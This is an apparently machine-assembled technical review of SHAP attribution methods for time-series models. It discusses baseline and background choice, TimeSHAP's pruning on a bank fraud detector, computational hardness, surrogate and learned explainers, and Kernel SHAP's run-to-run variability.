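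Filling with zeros makes more sense for images, where pixels near zero are often uninformative background, as Higgs, Jones and colleagues note in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026). *Visual Explanations with Attributions and Counterfactuals on Time Series Classification* (2023) points out that time series often lack such a value because their readings have no fixed bounds. A zero can be informative, as when a temperature of zero degrees Celsius indicates frost or a heart rate of zero indicates an emergency. Many benchmark datasets are rescaled to a mean of zero to get around this, so that a zero stands for an average reading. But a long stretch at exactly the average is still unusual, and the model cannot distinguish it from a placeholder. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) says this ambiguity arises because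 any replacement must itself be a valid input.

A classifier may associate the replacement value with one of its classes. Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, found signs of this in deletion tests. They scored an explanation by how much further the model's confidence fell when they replaced the most important points first instead of the least important. On FordB, a dataset with two classes, one combination of network and explanation method averaged 0.103 with zero filling. Judging by their class-adjusted figure, the score was about 0.19 for one class and 0.02 for the other. The model's confidence hardly changed for series in the second class, whichever replacement they tried. They did not test Kernel SHAP, but it relies on the same kind of replacement, so it would probably rate almost every part of those series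 as unimportant.

Their follow-up, *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (Baer, Grau and colleagues, 2025), used synthetic series in which the classes differed only in the height or length of one pattern. In some datasets, the pattern lasted 30 steps in one class and 60 in the other. Replacing values with zeros can shorten the long pattern until it resembles the short one, but it cannot lengthen the short one. Which class had the better explanations often depended on whether they were judged by deletion scores or by the known locations of the patterns.

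Some comparisons find little difference between fillers. Papadeas and colleagues found that zeros and averages usually scored about the same. *OperatorSHAP* (2026), which explains models of physical systems, reports no meaningful difference between zero and mean filling on two problems. However, it compared each filling with its own reference answer, so equal scores do not mean that the attributions agreed. It also advises against zeros where they are physically wrong. In a model of fluid seeping through porous ground, for example, setting a patch's permeability to zero makes the patch watertight.

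### The background sets the question

Because of efficiency, the attributions add up to the model's output on the series minus its output on the background, so their total depends on the background chosen. Suppose a classifier assigns a 98 percent probability of a fault to a machine's vibration recording and 97 percent to a series of zeros. With zeros as the background, the attributions add up to one percentage point, even if the recording contains an obvious fault. If the classifier assigned 3 percent to the zeros, the attributions for the same recording would add up to 95 points.

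The attributions therefore explain why the model's output differs from its output for the background, so changing the background changes what they explain. Le Nguyen and Ifrim argue that the choice of background is especially important in regression, where the predicted quantity has no natural alternative to compare it with. If a model predicts electricity use of 80 units, explaining why it did not predict 0 is different from explaining why it did not predict yesterday's 75. For weather forecasts, Higgs and colleagues suggest backgrounds including the usual conditions for that day of the year, a reference forecast or another member of the same set of forecasts.

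Kim and Park explained one test series from each of four datasets using ten different background sets, and Kernel SHAP's attributions changed more than those of the five other methods they compared. They treat these changes as instability, but some variation is appropriate if the model's average output differs between background sets, because the attributions must then add up to different totals.

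Le Nguyen and Ifrim propose choosing the background based on the model's average output on it. For a two-class classifier, this average should be close to 0.5, where the model's decision changes. For regression, it should be close to a reference value that the user chooses, and a simple way to achieve this is to pick training series for which the model predicts roughly that value.

An earlier version of the rule, in *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs* (Izzo, Lipani and colleagues, 2020), allows neutral outputs other than 0.5. It defines an output as neutral if the user's decision depends on whether the prediction falls above or below it. If an engineer inspects a machine whenever the risk of a fault exceeds 5 percent, the neutral output is 0.05, and a background with an output of 0.5 would explain the prediction relative to a threshold the engineer doesn't use.

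Izzo and colleagues point out that infinitely many inputs can produce the same neutral output, so fixing the output does not determine which input to use. For a model with a single layer, they narrow the choice by setting every feature to the same percentile of its own distribution, counted from the bottom if its weight is positive and from the top if it is negative. They then adjust the percentile until the output is neutral. This may work for a table, but it ignores the order of a time series. If the weights on successive readings alternate between positive and negative, the method could set the readings to the 70th percentile, the 30th, the 70th and so on, producing a zigzag.

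A set of background series can also satisfy the rule when none of them is neutral. If the classifier is almost certain about every training series and the two classes are equally common, its average output is 0.5. The attributions are then averages over comparisons with clear members of both classes, which is reasonable but different from a comparison with a borderline series.

More importantly, the rule constrains only the coalition in which every player is absent, so it does not rule out implausible hybrids like those that set off the alarm in the previous section.

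### A model that counts cycles

Le Nguyen and Ifrim tested their rule on artificial series of 200 steps, each flat except for two stretches of sine wave. The model is a short program they wrote themselves. It counts the cycles in each stretch to estimate its frequency, then returns the positive class if the two frequencies add up to more than 60.

The program's workings are known, so the correct attributions can be specified. Every step in a stretch receives that stretch's frequency minus 30, half the threshold of 60, and every silent step receives 0. For example, frequencies of 40 and 25 add up to 65, so the result is positive. Each step in the higher-frequency stretch receives 10, and each step in the lower-frequency one receives −5 because that stretch counts against the positive class.

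They explained 30 test series using their own sliding-window form of SHAP and five backgrounds. They compared the resulting attributions with the correct ones using cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same pattern, 0 for an unrelated one and −1 for the exact opposite.

| Background | Cosine similarity | Probability of the class predicted for the background | Run time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
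| All zeros | −0.174 | 1.00 | 0.06 |
| Average of the two class averages | 0.646 | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| Average of all training series | 0.708 | 0.99 | 0.06 |
| All 30 training series | 0.906 | 0.62 | 5.95 |
| A series on the decision boundary | 0.911 | 0.54 | 0.07 |

Zeros did worse than random numbers, which scored 0.003 in a related test. This is because a stretch of zeros has a frequency of zero, so putting it in place of a sine wave can only lower the program's total. A slow stretch can therefore never receive the negative attribution it should. The series on the decision boundary contains two stretches with a frequency of 30. Replacing a stretch of 20 with one of those raises the total by 10, so the slow stretch correctly counts against the positive class.

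The boundary series had a built-in advantage, however, because Le Nguyen and Ifrim defined the correct attribution as the difference from a frequency of 30, which is exactly what that series contains. The experiment shows that using the wrong background can make attributions very inaccurate when the question is about the decision boundary, but it cannot show that this is the right question to ask.

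Their regression test, in which the program returned the total frequency, supports the same point. When they asked why the total was not 0, zeros were the appropriate background and scored 0.922. When they asked why it was not 80, they used series with totals between 75 and 85, which scored 0.941. An all-zero background was therefore almost useless for one question and very good for another.

The model's output on the background does not explain all the differences in score either. The model's confidence was the same for the zeros and the average of the class averages, but their scores differed by 0.82. A user who checked only the model's confidence would have rejected both and could not have told which was worse.

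The test was also small and simple, with 30 single-channel test series, and a trained network may behave quite differently from a program that counts cycles. On five real datasets, Le Nguyen and Ifrim found that neither zeros nor either kind of average met their condition, so they used the whole training set. In the synthetic test, that took about a hundred times as long as using a single series. They did not try to construct a boundary series for the real data, where nobody can write one down from the model's rules. When they scored the resulting explanations, they replaced the most important points with zeros, the substitute that their first test had called into question.

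### Averages that resemble no real series

An average series may be unlike any series in the data, even if each of its values is typical for its time step. If one patient's heart beats at the start of each second and another's beats halfway through, their average shows twice as many beats at half the height. Averaging also reduces noise. The random fluctuations in an average of 100 independent recordings are only a tenth as large as in any one of them, so a model that responds to roughness would treat the average differently from a real recording.

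Higgs and colleagues encountered a physical version of the problem when they trained a neural network to forecast the Lorenz system, three equations that began as a simplified model of convection. The system's state circles one of two lobes, shaped like butterfly wings, and switches between them at irregular intervals. The state with all three variables at zero is a balance point that the system never visits in normal operation. The long-run average is little better, because the lobes mirror each other, so two of the variables, x and y, average zero and the mean lies between the lobes. If the system started with x and y at exactly zero, both would stay there and the state would never circle either lobe.

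A user who explains a forecast against that mean is asking why the forecast differs from the one the model would make for a state that does not occur.

### Jumps at the edges

Even a sensible replacement value can create an artificial jump where it meets the real data. Suppose a thermometer reads 20, 21, 24, 26, 24, 21 and 20 degrees over seven hours, and a coalition leaves out the middle five readings. Filling the gap with zeros produces a drop of 20 degrees at the start and a rise of 20 degrees at the end. Filling it with an average of 15 still produces two jumps of 5 degrees, although the largest real change between consecutive readings was 3. A coalition that leaves out several separate stretches can create such jumps at every edge.

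A model may respond to the jumps at the edges of a gap instead of the missing readings. *Solving nonlinear subsonic compressible flow in infinite domain via multi-stage neural networks* (2026) describes how replacing part of a smooth field with a constant creates sharp edges, which add high frequencies that the field did not contain. The paper deals with fields in space, but the same mathematics applies to a signal in time. A classifier that detects faults from high-frequency vibration could therefore mistake the edges of a gap for a fault.

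Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *SHAPEX*, proposed a way to avoid the jumps. Their method, ShapeX, learns short shapes that help to distinguish the classes, and treats the stretches of a series that match them as players. To remove a stretch, it draws a straight line between the stretch's first and last values. If the stretch runs from time a to time b, the substitute at time t is

B(t) = X(a) + (t − a) / (b − a) · ( X(b) − X(a) ),

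where X is the real series. For the thermometer, the middle five readings all become 21, so the afternoon peak disappears and no step exceeds one degree. The method needs no background data. Interpolation was not new, since LEFTIST, a method from 2019, already offered it alongside constant and random replacements.

Replacing part of a series with a straight line assumes that only its departure from that line matters. If the readings rose steadily from 20 to 26, replacing the middle five this way would leave them unchanged. A model that detects warming would then give the same output with or without them, so SHAP would give them no credit.

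The substitute also keeps the first and last values of the missing stretch, so it never removes the stretch completely. This would be a serious problem for the previous section's sensor forecaster, which returns the newest reading. If the missing stretch included that reading, the line would end at its real value and the forecast would not change. Huang and colleagues designed ShapeX for classification, where the last value usually has no special role.

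Interpolation doesn't solve the problem of the reference output either. When every player is absent, the whole series becomes a straight line from its first value to its last. The method doesn't ensure that the classifier's output for that line is neutral between classes, and ROCKET's output for a series of zeros suggests that it may strongly favor one class.

To measure how much the interpolation contributed, Huang and colleagues replaced it with zero filling. They scored explanations by how well they picked out the time steps labelled as important, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The score fell slightly but consistently, from 0.72 to 0.71 on heart recordings and by about 0.05 on three synthetic datasets. Two of ShapeX's training objectives, which keep the learned shapes accurate and varied, mattered far more. Removing either one lowered the score on heart recordings to 0.37 or less.

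Heart recordings suit interpolation because the labelled part is a sharp spike that rises from a fairly level line and returns to it. The labels also mark what clinicians consider important, which may not be what the network used. Le Nguyen and Ifrim's sine waves would be a harder test of interpolation. Each stretch starts and ends near zero, so a straight line across it would be almost the same as the zeros that scored −0.174.

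## A bank's fraud detector and the cost of long histories

Kernel SHAP needs one model call for every pairing of a coalition with a background row, whichever filler the user chooses. By default, the SHAP library samples up to 2M + 2,048 coalitions for M players. With 11 players, that limit is 2,070, enough to cover all 2,048 possible coalitions. With 12 players, the library samples at most 2,072 of the 4,096 possible coalitions.

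For the weather station's 336 cells, the budget rises to 2,720 coalitions, while the number of possible coalitions has 102 digits. With 100 background rows, that budget requires 272,000 model calls. If the calls run one after another at a millisecond each, an explanation takes four and a half minutes. Explaining a forecast for every hour of a year would take almost four weeks.

Explaining several outputs need not take more model calls than explaining one. As Zhao and colleagues note for TempShap, a single call returns the whole forecast, so the calls that explain tomorrow's first hour also provide the coalition values for the other 23. The background is easier to cut than the number of coalitions. The library's documentation suggests replacing a large background with a single reference value or a summary made by k-means, which groups similar rows and keeps the centre of each group. A single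 reference reduces the 272,000 calls to 2,720, but it makes the background cruder, which brings the problems described in the previous section.

TempShap samples orderings of the cells instead of separate coalitions. It starts with every cell absent, restores the cells one at a time in a random order, and then does the same in reverse order. With a single fill, each pass takes about 336 calls and yields one marginal contribution per cell. 2,720 calls allow eight passes, so each attribution is the average of eight marginal contributions.

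### Explaining a recurrent network

TimeSHAP, which Bento and colleagues published in 2021, was an early attempt to make such explanations practical to compute for long histories. They tested it on the account-takeover detector mentioned earlier, which belongs to the fraud-detection company Feedzai. The data contained about 20 million events, of which roughly 70 percent were logins, 20 percent transactions, and 10 percent "enrollments", such as a password change or a login on a new device.

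The detector is a recurrent neural network, which reads events one at a time. After each event, it updates a list of numbers called the hidden state, which carries forward information from earlier events. The score for a new transaction depends on both the transaction and the hidden state. Software that treats the new transaction as a row in a table changes only the transaction's features and leaves the hidden state as it was.

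Suppose a password change on a new device adds 0.5 to a fraud score, and a transfer a minute later adds 0.2. With the hidden state fixed, replacing the transfer with a reference input lowers the score from 0.7 to 0.5. The attributions of the transfer's features add up to 0.2, as SHAP's efficiency property requires. The other 0.5 becomes part of the reference output, so the password change receives no attribution.

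One could also treat the hidden state as an extra player and replace it along with the transaction's features. That gives the past a single attribution of 0.5, but doesn't reveal which event was responsible. Bento and colleagues instead replace parts of the whole input sequence and let the network recompute its hidden state from the beginning. They arrange the sequence as a grid with one row per feature and one column per event, and choose the players in one of three ways:

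- For event attributions, an absent player is a column, so all features of that event take their average values from the training data.
- For feature attributions, an absent player is a row, so the feature takes its average value in every event.
- For cell attributions, a player is one feature of one event, or a group of such cells.

The event attributions and the feature attributions each sum to the same total, because the full and empty coalitions produce the same two inputs in both cases. Both sets divide the same difference in score, so adding them together would count that difference twice.

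The average event serves as a single background row, so each coalition needs only one model call. Bento and colleagues sampled up to 32,000 coalitions per explanation and found that more would have added a lot of computation for little gain in stability. Like other averages, the average event can be unrealistic, since no customer performs an action halfway between a login and a transfer. Computing feature attributions also involves replacing a feature throughout the history, which can produce a long run of identical values.

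### Pruning old events

The median history in Bento and colleagues' test had about 139 events, and the longest had 2,187. They expected most old events to matter little, so they prune each history by combining its old events into one player before running Kernel SHAP.

1. Split the history into the latest event and all older events, and treat these two blocks as the only players.
2. Run the model with neither block, with each block alone and with both, and calculate the older block's exact Shapley value.
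3. If this value is closer to zero than a chosen tolerance, stop and keep the older block as a single player.
4. Otherwise, move the split one event further back and repeat.

With only two players, the older block's value is

φ(old) = ½ [ v(old) − v(neither) ] + ½ [ v(both) − v(recent) ].

The outputs for "neither" and "both" don't depend on where the split is, so each new split needs only two more calls. A history of 139 events therefore needs at most 278 calls, less than 1 percent of the 32,000 for the main calculation.

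Pruning can greatly reduce the number of coalitions. In Bento and colleagues' sequence A, which has 47 events, pruning keeps the latest 11 separate and combines the other 36 into one player. The resulting 12 players form 4,096 coalitions, compared with about 140 trillion for 47 players. Sequence B has 286 events. Pruning keeps the latest nine separate and combines the older ones, which leaves ten players and 1,024 coalitions.

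Pruning alone is not enough for cell attributions, because even 11 events with ten features each contain 110 cells. TimeSHAP therefore also groups cells:

1. Prune the old events, then calculate the event attributions and the feature attributions.
2. Mark every event and feature whose attribution exceeds a second threshold, which Bento and colleagues set at 0.1.
3. Make each cell where a marked event meets a marked feature a player of its own.
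4. For each marked event, combine its remaining cells into one player. Do the same for each marked feature.
5. Combine all other cells of the recent events into one player, and keep the pruned history as another.

The paper's example has 60 events with ten features each, or 600 cells. Pruning combines the first 53 events, and two events and three features exceed the threshold. The six cells where these events and features meet are each treated as a separate player. The remaining cells are grouped into seven more players, with one for the rest of each of the two events, one for the rest of each of the three features, and two for everything else. The 13 players form 8,192 coalitions, so the budget of 32,000 is enough to evaluate them all.

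### What pruning changed

Bento and colleagues took 1,000 randomly chosen sequences that the detector had flagged and pruned them at several tolerances. They explained the sequences ten times at each setting to measure how much the attributions varied between runs. The table gives the relative standard deviation, which is the standard deviation of an attribution divided by its mean.

| Tolerance | Median number of players | Largest number of players | Sequences short enough for exact values | Relative standard deviation |
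|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pruning | 138.5 | 2,187 | 10.0% | 1.71 |
| 0.005 | 33 | 2,171 | 27.3% | 1.19 |
| 0.01 | 23 | 1,132 | 36.5% | 1.09 |
| 0.025 | 14 | 1,130 | 58.3% | 0.98 |
| 0.05 | 9 | 879 | 78.8% | 0.68 |

They chose a tolerance of 0.025, which cut the median sequence to about a tenth of its original length. But more than 40 percent of the sequences still needed sampling, and at least one still had 1,130 players. One possible reason is that the tolerance applies to the total contribution of a block of events. A hundred old events that each add 0.001 to the score add 0.1 together, which is above the tolerance, so the rule cannot combine them all even though each one matters little.

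The explanations also gave Feedzai's analysts findings they could check. On average, the latest event accounted for 41 percent of the score and earlier events for 59 percent. The event just before the transaction mattered less than its neighbours, probably because it was often a login. In sequence B, which scored 0.84, the latest transaction had an attribution of only 0.001. An enrollment four events earlier had 0.48, and the transaction just before the latest one had 0.24. The enrollment began a familiar pattern in stolen accounts, in which a change of settings precedes a login and a transaction. Perturbing only the latest event would not have revealed that pattern.

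Client age also had a high average attribution, and a later audit found that the detector raised more false alarms for older clients. This is good evidence that the explanations can reveal a real problem. Two other features had attributions of zero in every sequence, and their values never changed in the raw data. The method guarantees an attribution of zero for a constant feature, because replacing a constant with its own average leaves the input unchanged.

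The detector had predicted fraud for all of these sequences, so the results do not show how much history it uses when it clears a customer, or which events contribute when it misses a fraud.

Reducing the number of model queries does not always make an explanation faster. Kim and Park timed several methods on electricity-transformer data, giving each the same number of queries. With 50 queries, Kernel SHAP took 0.026 seconds per explanation and TimeSHAP took 2.001. The difference grew almost in proportion to the number of queries, so one-off preparation such as pruning cannot explain it. TimeSHAP's software may run queries less efficiently, for example one by one instead of in batches.

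### When pruning and its variance figure mislead

Old events with opposite effects can cancel. Suppose a model adds up the effects of four events, from oldest to latest +0.30, −0.29, +0.05 and +0.40. The three older events together contribute 0.06, which exceeds the tolerance of 0.025, so the split moves back one event. The two oldest contribute 0.01, so pruning stops and combines them. The explanation then shows only 0.01 for the pair, although their separate effects are two of the three largest in the history.

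One more step would have revealed the problem, because the oldest event alone contributes 0.30. A safer rule would continue to the start of the history and prune only where every older block is also below the tolerance. This would take at most a few hundred calls for a typical sequence. Bento and colleagues plotted the older block's value at further splits for sequences A and B, and it fell steeply with distance, but two sequences are too few to show that this usually happens.

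Even the safer rule can fail if events interact. The alarm from the earlier example goes off if two successive readings differ by more than 1.5. Suppose both readings are 2, and any missing reading is replaced with the average, 0. The output is 1 if exactly one reading is missing, because the two values then differ by 2, and 0 otherwise. Adding the older reading first raises the output by 1, and adding it second lowers it by 1. Its Shapley value is therefore 0, so pruning treats it as unimportant, even though replacing it with the average would set off the alarm.

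Cell grouping has a similar weakness. Suppose two events have two features each, and the cells contribute +0.3 and −0.3 in the first event and −0.3 and +0.3 in the second. Each event and each feature then totals zero, so none exceeds the threshold. All four cells go into the leftover group, which also gets zero.

Events more than five steps back contributed almost nothing on average, but in a significant number of the bank's sequences, an event between five and 20 steps back had a large attribution. How far back the important events lie also depends on the application. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Techniques for Irregular Temporal Classification of Multidrug Resistance Acquisition* (Escudero-Arnanz, Soguero-Ruiz and colleagues, 2024) adapts TimeSHAP to intensive-care records with irregular measurements. Its model estimates at every time step whether a patient has acquired bacteria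 that resist several drugs. The explanations highlighted earlier laboratory cultures and the use of particular antibiotics. A tolerance that works for bank logins might remove useful detail from a patient's history.

The fall in relative standard deviation from 1.71 to 0.98 is also hard to interpret, because dividing by the mean exaggerates variation in attributions near zero. An attribution with a mean of 0.001 and a standard deviation of 0.002 has a ratio of 2, whereas one with a mean of 0.36 and a standard deviation of 0.036 has a ratio of only 0.1, even though its standard deviation is 18 times as large. Pruning removes many attributions near zero, so the ratio could fall even if the important events' attributions became no more stable.

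Exact explanations also complicate the comparison, because they do not vary between runs and pruning raised their share from 10 to 58.3 percent. If the published figures are plain averages over sequences, and exact sequences count as zero, then the variation for sequences that still needed sampling averaged about 1.9 before pruning and 2.35 after it. The improvement could therefore come entirely from the sequences that became short enough for exact computation. Those that remain long after pruning may be harder to explain. Standard deviations in units of the score, reported separately for the most important events, would settle the question.

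### When exact values are feasible

Instead of pruning, one can try to use the model's structure to calculate exact values without listing every coalition. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* proves that this is NP-hard for recurrent networks with ReLU units, which turn negative numbers into zero. A method is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A problem is NP-hard if an efficient method for it would also give efficient methods for a large family of problems for which nobody has found one.

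The proof relies on the efficiency property. Suppose a network outputs 1 for sequences it flags and 0 for all others, and a user explains a sequence that it does not flag. If the background contains all possible sequences equally often, the attributions add up to minus the share of sequences that the network flags. Anyone who could calculate the attributions quickly could therefore tell whether the network flags any sequence. The paper shows that this is as hard as the NP-hard problem of deciding whether some string differs from each string in a list in at most k places.

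This result holds even when the inputs are independent, so correlation over time does not cause the difficulty. The paper also proves a related hardness result for a single background row, so using just one does not solve the problem. These theorems do not directly cover Feedzai's detector, which uses a different kind of recurrent unit. They also concern the worst case, so a particular network may be easier to explain.

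Other models, including linear regression, decision trees and sums of trees that predict a quantity, allow efficient exact computation of SHAP values with marginal filling. Exact computation is hard for ensembles of trees that classify by majority vote.

*SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (Marzouk, Bassan and Katz, 2025) extended the efficient cases to tensor trains, which represent a function as a chain of small arrays, one for each input. Recurrent networks with linear updates can take this form. A computer can multiply neighbouring pairs of arrays in parallel, then repeat this with the results until one array remains, which takes nine rounds for a chain of 336. The method applies to inputs with a finite number of possible values, and the number of processors used in one step of the construction grows with the cube of the number of inputs. The cube of 336 is about 38 million, so the result is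 more theoretical than practical for now.

The same work studied binarized neural networks, whose weights and internal signals are all −1 or 1. Computing exact SHAP values remains hard even when the network has a single hidden layer, so making a network shallower does not make it easy to explain. The computation becomes efficient if the number of units per layer stays below a fixed limit.

### Explaining a stand-in model

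Trees are easy to explain exactly, so one can train them to imitate a model that is harder to explain. *TsSHAP* (Raykar, Jati and colleagues, 2023) does this for single-channel forecasting models.

1. Run the forecaster at many points in the past, each time giving it only the data available up to then, and record its forecasts.
2. Describe each point with features that people can understand, such as last week's sales, the highest value in the past three days or whether the date is a holiday.
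3. Train an ensemble of decision trees to predict the recorded forecasts, rather than the real outcomes, from these features.
4. Apply TreeSHAP to the trees.

The user gets a few readable reasons instead of hundreds of cells. In a test on weekly sales of jeans, one forecaster repeated the value from 52 weeks earlier, and TsSHAP correctly ranked that value as the most important.

However, the attributions add up to the trees' forecast, which may differ from the original model's. On daily sales of jeans, the two forecasts differed by about 2 percent when the original model repeated the latest value, but by 16 percent when it used exponential smoothing, a weighted average of past values. Raykar and colleagues found that the error generally grew with the complexity of the original model, so the trees are least reliable as a stand-in for the complex models that most need explaining.

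The readable features also overlap, since yesterday's sales help determine the maximum of the past three days. Marginal filling can pair sales of 500 yesterday with a three-day maximum of 300, an impossible combination. Using trees makes the calculation fast but doesn't prevent these unrealistic inputs.

*Faithful and Interpretable Explanations for Complex Ensemble Time Series Forecasts* (2025) applies a similar approach to AutoGluon, which combines several forecasting models. The method limits the number of past values among the features to avoid spreading the credit too thinly, and it checks how faithful the explanations are. It can also adjust the attributions to add up to AutoGluon's forecast, but the division among the features still comes from the trees.

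### Learning to produce the attributions

*FastSHAP* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) still explains the original model, but trains a second neural network to produce the attributions. Creating training examples with correct Shapley values would take too much computation, so the training uses Kernel SHAP's regression instead. The second network outputs attributions for a random input, and training reduces the squared difference between a random coalition's real value and the value those attributions imply. Over many inputs, the network learns to predict what a separate regression would have found for each one. If the attributions don't add up to the right total, a final step can divide the gap equally among the players.

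Nearly all of FastSHAP's computing time goes to training. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, training took 694 minutes, after which FastSHAP explained 1,000 images in 0.04 minutes. Kernel SHAP needed no training but took 454 minutes to explain the same images. FastSHAP therefore takes less time overall when there are more than about 1,530 images to explain. On Imagenette, a set of larger photographs, the threshold was about 135.

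On three tables of data, Kernel SHAP needed between 1,200 and 2,000 model evaluations per explanation to match FastSHAP's accuracy. The tests covered tables with up to 96 columns and images divided into 196 patches, but no time series. A bank that explains thousands of alerts could benefit from FastSHAP, but would have to train a new explainer whenever it changed the detector. A trained explainer gives the same answer each time it is run for the same alert, so getting the same answer again isn't evidence that the answer is accurate.

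### Large pretrained forecasters

The time each model call takes matters more as forecasting models grow. Chronos-2 is a large model pretrained on many kinds of time series that can forecast a new series without further training. In *Explainable Load Forecasting with Covariate-Informed Time Series Foundation Models*, Hertel, Schäfer and colleagues (2026) used it to predict electricity demand in southwestern Germany. It accepts up to 8,192 hours of past demand, and a prediction took 65.6 milliseconds. With one player per hour, the SHAP library would evaluate 18,432 coalitions by default. With 100 background rows and one call at a time, a single explanation would take about 34 hours. TabPFN-TS, another pretrained model in the study, took 5.5 seconds per prediction, or 84 times as long.

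Hertel and colleagues reduced the problem to seven players. Four are periods of past demand, and the others are temperature, sunlight and holidays. Seven players form only 128 coalitions, so no sampling is necessary. The two models they explained, Chronos-2 and TabPFN-TS, can also work with missing inputs, so no background rows are needed. The researchers left out the oldest hours by shortening the history. They left out later periods by marking the values as missing for Chronos-2 and deleting the rows for TabPFN-TS. An exact explanation took 5.1 seconds for Chronos-2 and about six minutes for TabPFN-TS.

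Chronos-2 distinguishes a missing value from a measured zero, so this approach avoids the ambiguity of zero filling. The attributions still depend on how well the model forecasts with parts of its input missing. When every player is absent, the model has no data to forecast from, so the researchers use average demand over a long past period as the reference output.

A forecaster can also learn to handle missing inputs during training. *Explainable time-series forecasting with sampling-free SHAP for Transformers* (Hertel, Pütz and colleagues, 2025) introduces SHAPformer, which trains on incomplete inputs and blocks the connections through which absent groups of inputs would affect the forecast. On real demand data, an exact explanation over these groups took 0.60 seconds. The SHAP library's Permutation Explainer took 484 seconds to explain a comparable network approximately, using ten random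 orders of the individual inputs. Most of the difference came from grouping the inputs, which reduced the time for that same network to 3.5 seconds even with background rows.

SHAPformer's forecast error was only about 1 percent higher than the comparable network's, although training took considerably longer. On synthetic data with known answers, its explanations were close to correct, except that they understated the importance of the month. But the method explains only a model trained this way, so a bank could not apply it to an existing fraud detector.

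Grouping limits what we can learn from the exact values. For Chronos-2, the last 24 hours accounted for 22 percent of total importance, and everything more than four weeks old accounted for 24 percent. That older period can contain more than 7,500 hours, all covered by a single number.

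## Running the same explanation twice

Because Kernel SHAP relies on random samples, a second explanation of the same prediction can differ from the first. This run-to-run variation has two sources:

- Sampled coalitions: each run fits its regression to the outputs of a different set of coalitions.
- Sampled background rows: each run may fill in the absent players from a different set of past cases, which changes the value of almost every coalition.

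Retraining the model can also change an explanation, because training usually involves random numbers. This is not run-to-run variation, since the model is no longer the same. Two models can reach the same prediction in different ways, and their explanations should then differ.

An analyst can separate these effects by changing one thing at a time, for example by keeping the same model and background rows while drawing new coalitions. Fixing the random seed only hides the variation, because the software then makes the same draws in every run and repeats whatever error they produce.

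### Which coalitions Kernel SHAP leaves to chance

The SHAP library chooses only some of its coalitions at random. *Shaping Up SHAP* (Kelodjou, Rozé and colleagues, 2023) describes the procedure in terms of layers. Layer 1 contains the coalitions with one player present or one player absent, layer 2 those with two present or two absent, and so on. Starting with layer 1, the library includes every coalition in a layer if two conditions hold. The remaining budget must be large enough to cover the whole layer, and random sampling with that budget must be enough to draw at least as many coalitions from the layer as it contains. Once a layer fails either condition, the library uses the rest of the budget for random draws from that layer and all later ones.

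In one example, a model has 15 inputs and the budget is 1,200 coalitions. The library includes all 30 coalitions in layer 1 and all 210 in layer 2. The remaining 960 would be enough for the 910 coalitions in layer 3, but random sampling would draw only about 250 from that layer. The library therefore stops filling layers and samples from layers 3 to 7.

For the weather station's 336 cells, layer 1 contains 672 coalitions and layer 2 contains 112,560. The default budget of 2,720 could cover layer 1, but the library does not complete that layer because random sampling would draw only about 427 coalitions from it. It would need a budget of about 4,300 to do so. With the default settings, the library picks all coalitions at random except the empty and full ones, and about half of the cells never appear alone.

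Kelodjou and colleagues show the effect on Dry Bean, a dataset that describes beans by 16 measurements. With a budget of 200 coalitions, Kernel SHAP can complete layer 1 but not layer 2, which has 240. They limited each explanation to four features and explained the same bean three times with identical settings. The three runs did not select the same four features.

The paper reports a Jaccard coefficient of 0.74 over 20 runs, defined as the number of features that appear in every explanation divided by the number that appear in at least one. By that definition, 20 sets of four features would score 1 if they were identical and at most 0.6 otherwise, so the 0.74 is probably an average over pairs of runs. If so, and if no pair differed by more than one feature, about two-thirds of the pairs differed by one.

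### Filling the layers in order

The proposed remedy, ST-SHAP, drops the condition that compares each layer with random sampling. It completes the layers in order until the remaining budget can't cover a whole layer, then samples only from that layer. With 15 inputs and a budget of 1,200, it completes layers 1 to 3 and draws the last 50 coalitions at random from layer 4. A budget of 30, 240 or 1,150 covers exactly one, two or three layers, so there is no random sampling.

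Kelodjou and colleagues tested ST-SHAP with several types of model on eight tables, which had 12 to 57 features. They explained ten cases per table 20 times each. Whenever the budget matched complete layers, all 20 explanations of a case selected the same features. At other budgets, ST-SHAP was still usually more stable than Kernel SHAP.

It also matched Kernel SHAP on fidelity, which is how well the fitted regression reproduced the model's outputs. However, they measured this on the same coalitions they had used to fit the regression. Fidelity tended to fall as the budget grew on Dry Bean, because the regression had to fit a more varied set of coalitions. A high score with a small budget may therefore only mean that the coalitions were easy to fit.

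Comparing attributions with exact Shapley values is more informative. Kelodjou and colleagues did this for five of the data tables, using attributions from layer 1 alone. The table shows some of the average R² values, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means that the attributions were no closer to the exact values than if every feature had received the same number.

| Dataset | Model | Rank correlation | R² |
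|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | Random forest | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Adult | Neural network | 0.87 | 0.41 |
| Dry Bean | Support vector machine | 0.86 | −0.07 |
| Credit Card | Random forest | 0.64 | 0.02 |

Layer 1 worked very well on Boston for all three models. On Credit Card, the random forest's explanations were perfectly repeatable but almost useless as estimates of the Shapley values. This result rests on only ten cases, but it shows that repeatability does not guarantee accuracy. On Dry Bean, the median R² was 0.51, and a few bad cases pulled down the average.

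The formula for layer 1 averages two effects for each player: the change in output when the player joins the empty coalition and the change when it joins last. It then adds the same correction to every player's attribution so that the total matches the prediction. The problem is that the formula ignores what a player adds to coalitions between these two extremes.

This is especially a problem when many inputs carry the same evidence, as neighbouring readings in a series often do. Suppose an alarm goes off if at least ten of the last 24 hourly readings exceed a limit. Today 20 of them exceed it, and every background reading is below it. Keeping one of today's readings and replacing the rest with background readings leaves the alarm off, and replacing only one leaves it on, so no reading has any effect in layer 1. The correction then gives every hour the same attribution, 1/24 or about 0.042,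 including the four hours with low readings. The true Shapley values are 0.05 for each high reading and 0 for each low one.

Completing more layers would not help until layer 10. Coalitions with nine or fewer readings never set off the alarm, and coalitions missing nine or fewer always do, so the more than five million coalitions in layers 1 to 9 contain no information about which hours matter. Kernel SHAP's default budget for 24 players is only 2,096 coalitions, but in about one in eight of its random draws, the output would depend on which readings are present. Its attributions would differ between runs, but on average they would favour the right hours.

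### Drawing a new background

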